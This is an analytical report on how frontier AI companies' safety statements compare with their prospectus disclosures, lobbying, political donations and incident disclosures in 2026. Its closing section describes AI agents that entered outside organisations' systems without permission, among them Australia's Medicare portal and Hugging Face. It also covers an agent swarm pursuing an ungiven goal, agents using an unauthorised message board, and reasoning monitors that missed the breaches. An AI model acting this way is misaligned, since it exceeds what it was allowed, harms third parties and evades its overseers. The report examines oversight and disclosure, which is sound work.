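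In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could work together towards a goal nobody had given them. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

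He also said he had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers something to study. He believes that even one or two more years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

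Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would accept embedded assessors, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. The second needs government help because competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. He therefore wanted a legal waiver, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

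#### Who agreed

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to keep China out of AI governance.

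Zuckerberg was the main dissenter among the developers' leaders. On 15 September he cited Meta's decision to delay a model and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that one company can hold back a launch without an agreement, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that competition will hurt companies that do this repeatedly.

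Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. Amodei's essay had been broader: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Anthropic may have meant the narrower version all along, but readers learned of it only when the company was launching a new product.

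#### The November proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation, published on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it.
- A government agency or licensed outside body tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release.
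- Every frontier developer admits independent assessors with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop work on a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

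Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. METR's staff inside the company could check both if their agreement allows it, which would make the promises much stronger.

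Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is practical and better ways to verify an agreement with China might change his mind; otherwise, verification is irrelevant. thezvi also finds no explanation for Amodei's confidence that developers can build very capable AI safely.

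### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the same choices to investors in its prospectus. Reuters saw a draft in September, and the company filed the public version on 26 October.

| Subject | Essay of 12 September | Prospectus | Essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing alone | Only embedded assessors | A delay of more than a month to pretraining, and a warning that safety measures could put Anthropic behind competitors | A delay of at least six weeks, and a 14-day wait |
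| AI that improves AI | Something to pursue "very carefully, if at all" | The core of the business plan, as thezvi reads it | No AI system should build its successor without people |
| New models | Slower gains in capability across the industry | A steady series of overlapping releases that drives revenue | General release of some newer models on hold |

The prospectus and the essays conflict most over AI that improves AI. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei says could outrun people's ability to control AI. Amodei's November essay distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from AI that replaces them, and this distinction can reconcile the two positions. But a company whose business plan depends on AI that helps researchers will be under pressure to come very close to replacing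 them.

Slowing down would also be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic tells investors that its safety work is resource-intensive, with unclear returns. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

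The prospectus also contains evidence in Anthropic's favour. thezvi concluded from it that the company wouldn't do more to pace itself than admit assessors, but Tech Trenches found the training delay listed among the risk factors. Anthropic was therefore willing to slow at least one training run without waiting for competitors. Amodei has also said that holding back the model Mythos from February to June probably lost the company much of its several-month lead. These delays set Anthropic back, but it chose their length and could end them at any time, which is very different from accepting a limit on its pace.

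### What executives may say around a listing

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally can't offer shares to the public until it publicly files its registration statement. Between that filing and clearance by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it can make written offers only through the prospectus and a few other permitted documents. American law defines an offer broadly enough to include publicity that arouses investors' interest, so lawyers tell executives to say very little during this time, known as the quiet period. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the listing, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, Salesforce postponed its listing after its chief executive cooperated with a newspaper profile, and Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus.

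Securities rules permit some announcements about a planned share offering. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, using Rule 135, which permits a short notice with basic facts. It said that it hadn't set the number of shares or the price, and that the notice wasn't an offer to sell.

A chief executive can also discuss public policy before a listing. One exemption covers statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to prevent their further distribution during those 30 days. Amodei published his September essay 44 days before the filing. Companies become more cautious as the listing approaches. In October Anthropic declined to answer questions about its prospectus, citing quiet-period rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic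 says its goal is to help humanity*. Such rules can therefore keep a developer's leaders from answering the public when a listing makes their safety promises most newsworthy.

The prospectus carries more legal risk than an essay. Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving intent to deceive, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore describe dangers at length and make promises cautiously. John Coffee, a securities-law scholar at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if a disaster occurs. The prospectus's account of a delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders did postpone a training run, because inventing it could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

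A listed company must also give all investors simultaneous access to information that could move its share price. In 2012, Reed Hastings, now an Anthropic director, posted Netflix's viewing figures on Facebook. The SEC investigated and concluded that companies may use social media if they have told investors where to look. The same principle applies when a chief executive posts news about a training schedule on a personal website.

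### Expertise, self-interest or both

Legislators need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha sees Amodei as an expert who feels obliged to describe what he expects, and rejects the idea that he is protecting his market position. Some of Amodei's requests would clearly cost Anthropic money. He wants the authorities to be able to block its models, and the company to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if it has complied with AI regulation.

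In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the response. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Dagens PS reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings might be "PR and marketing" before the listings. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November essay. But index funds also had to buy them that day, so Tech Trenches doesn't attribute the whole rise to Amodei.

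Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks such rules would let established companies write the law and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators themselves in line.

Suppose every frontier developer had to pay $10 million a year for an audit. A company with revenue of $70 billion would spend about 0.01% of it, while one just above SB 53's threshold of $500 million would spend 2%. Small start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing, so Le Pogam's argument applies better to medium-sized challengers than to start-ups. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait, by contrast, would most burden whichever company has the best model. Anthropic would give up more than its rivals if it were in the lead, but would gain time to catch up if it fell behind.

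In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with moral and commercial motives can support the same law. Baptists had religious reasons for wanting American states to ban alcohol sales on Sundays, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors for the day. An AI company can play both roles, because its leaders may sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it. Trying to establish their motives is therefore less useful than asking whom the rule would burden, whom it would benefit and whether independent experts would recommend it.

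### Research on corporate influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies might steer regulation towards their own interests. The experts most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). They worried mainly that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The study reports what these experts have seen or fear, so it can't measure how often companies actually changed a law.

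In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. This gives legislators a reason to ask about funding before they treat academics as a check on industry, although a grant doesn't prove that a researcher's advice is biased.

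Internal documents can show influence more directly. In June 2023, Time published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had argued privately in 2022 that the EU's AI Act shouldn't automatically class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament approved didn't do so. When Time published the documents, Altman was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. Other companies and governments had made similar arguments, so the documents don't prove that OpenAI caused the change, but they show that a company can call for regulation in general while opposing a particular rule.

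Frank Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources won much less often than people assume. Defenders of existing policy had the biggest advantage. This suggests that AI developers who want to avoid new laws have an easier task than those who ask for them. It is also a reason to give a company little credit for supporting a bill that has almost no chance of passing.

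### A position that outsiders can check

A developer should publish the name of the person or body that approved each important position, and state whether the board discussed it. Amodei commits Anthropic to action in essays on his personal website, so a reader can't tell whether the directors agreed. Anthropic could send its positions on major bills to the board, as it already does with changes to its scaling policy.

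The text also needs a date and a stable meaning. Anthropic could have added a dated note to the original essay explaining its narrower reading of the September call, where people who had relied on the broader wording would have seen it.

Companies should be free to change their policy positions, provided they explain why. Amodei did this well in September, when he explained why slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023 and what had changed since. OpenAI could do the same by publishing its 2024 letter against SB 1047 beside its 2026 letter on SB 53 and explaining which of its earlier objections it has dropped. Legislators could then judge whether OpenAI's support for audits and shutdown controls is likely to last after public anger over the Hugging Face attack fades.

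## Paying for political influence and checking it against public statements

A company can announce one position on a bill and pay people to push for another. Its money can reach legislators and voters through lobbyists, trade associations, political committees, nonprofits, researchers and its own executives. US law requires some of this spending to be disclosed within two days but allows some of it to stay secret permanently.

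### What becomes public, and when

Companies may not give money to candidates for Congress or the presidency, but they can usually give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a political committee that spends on elections independently and may not give to candidates. The table lists the main federal disclosure rules. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects campaign reports, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects tax returns.

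| Route | What becomes public | Who receives the report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Total spending, bills and topics, government bodies contacted, lobbyists' names | Congress | 20 days after each quarter |
| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying, and any member that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards it and helps direct it | Congress | 20 days after each quarter |
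| Super PACs | Spending, and donors of more than $200 | FEC | Monthly or quarterly in election years, sometimes only twice in other years; large advertising purchases within one or two days |
| Nonprofit advocacy groups | Spending for or against candidates, and yearly accounts that usually omit donors' names | FEC and IRS | One or two days for large election spending; up to about 11 months after the financial year for accounts |
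| Grants to researchers | Grants from a charitable foundation, but not usually those from a company | IRS | Up to about 11 months after the financial year |
| Executives' personal gifts | Name, employer and amount, for gifts above $200 | FEC, from the recipient | On the recipient's schedule |

Lobbying reports give only a partial account of how a company lobbies. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven lobbyists and about 20 bills and other measures, including the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip exports. It doesn't show whether Anthropic supported any of them, because the form has no place for a position. One entry, "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover almost any AI bill. A chief executive who occasionally visits senators usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

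Nonprofits leave the largest gap in public information about who funds political influence. Leading the Future, the biggest political network opposed to strict AI rules, includes a nonprofit called Build American AI that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, is also a nonprofit, and the public knows about Anthropic's donation to the group mainly because Anthropic announced it.

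States have their own rules, and some are stricter. California requires sponsored committees to include their sponsors in their full names. In January 2026, a California filing by OpenAI (2026) listed a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI policy executive, certified the filing, but her signature doesn't show who approved the spending.

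### Lobbying totals for six companies

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent more than the three combined.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
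| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Google | $4.1 million (Alphabet) | $3.57 million, or $5.3 million for Alphabet | Usually more than $3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $2.69 million | At least $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

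All these figures come from the companies' filings. Most of the first-quarter totals appear in a list by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). The second-quarter totals come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and from a count by the political reform group Issue One, *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). Meta's latest total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The last entries for Google and Microsoft are their normal minimums, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

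Small differences between companies' lobbying totals mean little because companies define lobbying differently. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the federal disclosure law, while Nvidia uses one from tax law that also covers lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public. Totals also vary by source. Issue One's total for Alphabet is almost 50% larger than the Axios total for Google, perhaps because Issue One included more of the group's companies or outside lobbyists. Comparisons over time are therefore more reliable when all the totals come from one source.

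Lobbying totals are also weak evidence about any one bill. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reports that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI regulation. The companies were also lobbying on many other subjects, and the ban failed.

The topics listed in a lobbying report can be more informative than the total spent. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This fits Sam Altman's public support for pacing frontier AI development, which may need such protection.

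Trade associations spend much less than the largest companies. Issue One found that TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying from April to June, and NetChoice spent $60,000.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The AI super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It backs candidates in both parties who oppose a patchwork of state AI laws, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built up a large fund to reward allies and punish opponents.

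The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network or been promised but not yet paid. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, about half of the main committee's total. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

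The opposing network, Public First, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the autumn, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's $40 million was about 19 times what it spent on federal lobbying in its record quarter.

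The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Think Big spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Think Big's advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities, so a voter could have watched them without learning that the dispute was about AI.

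NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) counted the results in November:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Notable win | Bores's defeat | The election of Scott Wiener, author of California's SB 53 |
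| Notable loss | Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina | Bores's defeat |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that its money won more votes. Both networks also did most of their work in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by the Intercept, puts their combined primary spending at $50.7 million and says only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one exception, American Mission and a related committee spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

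Spending on candidates also did little to ensure that they would support the donors' policies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. But the network can benefit even when some allies disagree with it, because a legislator who has seen what happened to Bores may decide not to write a strict AI law.

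Meta has concentrated on state politics through its own committees. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races, starting in Texas and Illinois. Its committees include the national American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. The committees file many of their reports on state races with state agencies, so anyone who searches only federal records will underestimate Meta's spending.

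Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, about four times what Leading the Future and Public First spent together. Musk controls xAI, but he has many other political interests, so it would be wrong to count the whole amount as spending on AI policy.

### A company's gift and an executive's

Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action, while Brockman and his wife gave their own money to Leading the Future. A company's gift uses shareholders' money and normally reflects a management decision, whereas an executive's gift may reflect only that person's opinion. News reports often don't clearly distinguish the two. NDTV Profit, for example, names both Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as funders of Public First.

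A board can require its approval for company gifts or let managers make them within a budget, and either way it can refuse the next one. When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026, it explained its reasons but didn't say whether its directors had voted on it. The full $40 million was about five hours of revenue at Anthropic's recent rate, so a rule based only on size might never have brought it to the board. But a donation meant to change who sits in Congress can affect a company's reputation far more than an ordinary purchase of the same size.

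OpenAI's board had much less power over Brockman's gift. California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and this probably protects even a company's president. The directors could still have asked him not to give, or said publicly that he didn't speak for OpenAI.

Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many of his colleagues objected to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. By the election, he and his wife had given $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). That total includes gifts outside the AI networks.

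Even a purely personal gift can reveal something about a company's leadership. Brockman signed the White House Accord on OpenAI's behalf, so he sometimes speaks for the company on AI policy, and much of his wealth depends on its success. Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from giving to federal super PACs, but it doesn't bar their executives. A rule that covered only company accounts would therefore miss one of the industry's most important sources of political money.

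### Board approval in ordinary companies

Neither Delaware law nor federal securities law requires a board to approve political gifts. Since late 2015, Congress has repeatedly barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from making companies disclose these gifts. Many large companies have adopted voluntary rules under pressure from shareholders. The Center for Political Accountability, which grades S&P 500 companies each year, reports that more than half say their boards oversee political spending. Microsoft gives this task to a board committee and publishes lists of its political contributions and trade associations.

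Britain's Companies Act 2006 goes much further, generally requiring shareholders' approval before a company gives more than £5,000 to political causes in a year. Directors who give the money without that approval may have to repay it themselves. A similar vote at Anthropic or Meta would change little, because the founders could win it. A vote by independent directors would be a better check there.

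A frontier developer could adopt a fairly simple policy:

- A committee of independent directors approves every gift to a super PAC, political nonprofit or ballot campaign.
- The company publishes each payment within a month, including the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying.
- It names the associations it belongs to and says when it disagrees with them on an important bill.
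- Executives who speak for the company on policy voluntarily tell the committee about large personal gifts on the same subject.

Public First's donors and their opponents both have reason to fear boycotts or retaliation from politicians if they disclose their gifts. A company that discloses its gifts while its rivals hide theirs will attract more of the criticism, which is an argument for one legal rule for all companies.

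### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Donor secrecy also protects nonprofits that criticise AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit against it to demand that several of them provide information about themselves. They included Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

That October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena to his home at dinnertime. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that he had refused to hand them over. He denied that Musk was behind Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists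 and congressional offices.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that it was reasonable to ask who funded groups that took Musk's side and whether they were coordinating with him. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had suggested changes to make it fit with other rules.

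Kwon's explanation persuasively justifies asking whether Musk had paid for Encode's brief. Musk had also funded one subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, years earlier. But Kwon's explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed private messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether Altman had broken a promise to Musk. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than people had first realised, and NBC News counted at least seven. Even a lawful subpoena can burden a group with a handful of staff, who must hire a lawyer and may become more careful about whom they talk to.

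The dispute also caused disagreement inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who then led its Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that the company shouldn't become a frightening power.

### A ledger for New York's RAISE Act

Listing what happened with one bill in date order lets readers compare a company's words with its spending. Limiting the list to one bill keeps vague statements such as "we support regulation" from counting as support for a particular rule. The ledger below covers the RAISE Act. A dash means the ledger has no entry.

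| Date | Public statement | Lobbying disclosure | Trade association's position | Money spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic's Jack Clark says it has no official position and worries about fines on small companies | – | The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, calls the bill unworkable | – |
| November 2025 | – | – | – | Leading the Future names Bores as its first target |
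| December 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcome the amended law and ask for a federal one | OpenAI reports $890,000 of federal lobbying for the quarter | – | The Brockmans have given $25 million to Leading the Future by the end of the year |
| February 2026 | Anthropic announces its support for Public First Action | – | – | Anthropic gives the group $20 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic opposes a federal override of state laws without strong federal rules | Anthropic reports $1.97 million for the quarter, listing AI legislation in general | – | Leading the Future's affiliate spends over $8 million against Bores, and Public First $15 million for him |
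| September 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | OpenAI reports $1.53 million for the quarter, listing AI safety oversight | – | – |

OpenAI's December figure comes from its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), the standard quarterly federal lobbying report. These reports are relevant because a federal law could override New York's RAISE Act, but they don't cover lobbying of the state government. New York keeps its own register, where lobbyists report every two months and list bill numbers. Those reports would be the most useful addition to the figures here.

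The super PACs had to report their large advertising purchases before the vote, so voters could have known about them. Anthropic signed its report for April to June on 20 July, about four weeks after Bores lost, which was too late for voters to see it.

#### Reading the ledger

OpenAI's entries appear to conflict. The company welcomed the amended law, but its president, Brockman, had paid for much of a network that then helped to defeat the law's author, Bores. The innocent explanation is that Brockman disagreed with the company, or wanted one federal law instead of many state ones. Evidence that OpenAI's policy staff had helped choose Bores as a target would make that explanation much less plausible.

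Anthropic had no position on the original bill, but it later funded Public First, which spent $15 million on the bill's author. This looks more like a change of view than a contradiction, because Anthropic had welcomed the law by then and Public First chose its own candidates. However, Anthropic gave its own money, so it is more responsible for how Public First used it than OpenAI is for Brockman's gift.

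Each donor's share of a group's funds gives an estimate of that donor's share of the group's spending on Bores. Anthropic supplied half of Public First Action's $80 million, so its share would be about $7.5 million of the $15 million. The Brockmans supplied about half of the money that Leading the Future's main committee had reported, so theirs would be about $4 million of the $8 million. If the network did raise $125 million, their share falls to a fifth, or $1.6 million. These figures are rough because a group can use one donor's money for advertisements and another's for rent.

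The AI Alliance's opposition is some evidence about Meta, which is a member, but an association with many members rarely represents all of them on every bill. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had helped write the letter, or had praised the bill in public without correcting the Alliance. The opposition is not evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither belongs to the Alliance.

An entry in a lobbying report is even weaker evidence, because it lists a topic but not the company's position on it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. A company can also have good reason to change its position after legislators rewrite a bill, as they did with the RAISE Act.

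A company would be most clearly inconsistent if it publicly supported a provision while privately asking legislators to remove it, or if it spent money to defeat a bill it claimed to support. The best evidence is usually a letter or a proposed amendment, which journalists can sometimes obtain through public records requests. Developers could make it much easier to check their statements against their lobbying by publishing what their lobbyists send to legislators.

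## Which safeguards acted in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. The incidents are the best evidence so far of who inside or outside a developer notices a failure, who acts on it and how soon the developer's leaders disclose it.

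### Dates and delays

On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident publicly on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

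Less is public about the other developers. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's incidents arose in tests dating back to April. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian article citing Reuters, says Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed their incidents months after they happened.

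| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | When outsiders learned of it | Delay | Who ordered the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, while reviewing past agent activity | August | Australia's government on 10 September, the public on 23 September | 84 days to the government, 97 to the public | – |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | 10 days until OpenAI's admission | – |
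| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | When a reviewer acknowledged the alert | 25 September | 5 days | Staff stopped the run by hand |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August | Months | – |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | September | Three to five months | – |

A dash means the table has no entry. The dates in the fourth column are for the company as a whole, and its executives may have found out later.

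OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. It discovered the breach sometime in August, so discovery took between 44 and 74 days, and OpenAI waited the remaining 10 to 40 days before reporting it. That wait is a better measure of candour than the full 84 days, because executives can't report a breach they don't know about. But they also decide how much monitoring to pay for, so they can be responsible for slow discovery too.

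Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical counterparts instead of ministers. Both explanations are believable, but neither identifies a senior person responsible for deciding when to tell a foreign government.

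OpenAI was much faster in the Hugging Face incident, admitting responsibility the day after it connected the attack to itself. By then the attack had been public for five days. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

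A less serious incident went undisclosed for longer. In late May, OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Someone using OpenAI's network looked at the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September, 76 days after the visit.

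The visit doesn't prove that any executive knew in June. But NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known of the episode and chosen not to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the posts didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

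### Warnings that reached OpenAI's staff

OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The intrusion began two weeks later.

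OpenAI had another chance on 5 July, when its security team opened an incident after an internal service failed. The team dealt with the problems it had found, and cyber tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for that response weren't aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

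These employees needed a reliable way to get a technical observation to someone with the authority to stop a test, which whistleblower protection wouldn't have given them. As far as the published accounts show, they weren't trying to expose anything that management wanted to hide.

OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. Fortune (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its newer Astra model can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

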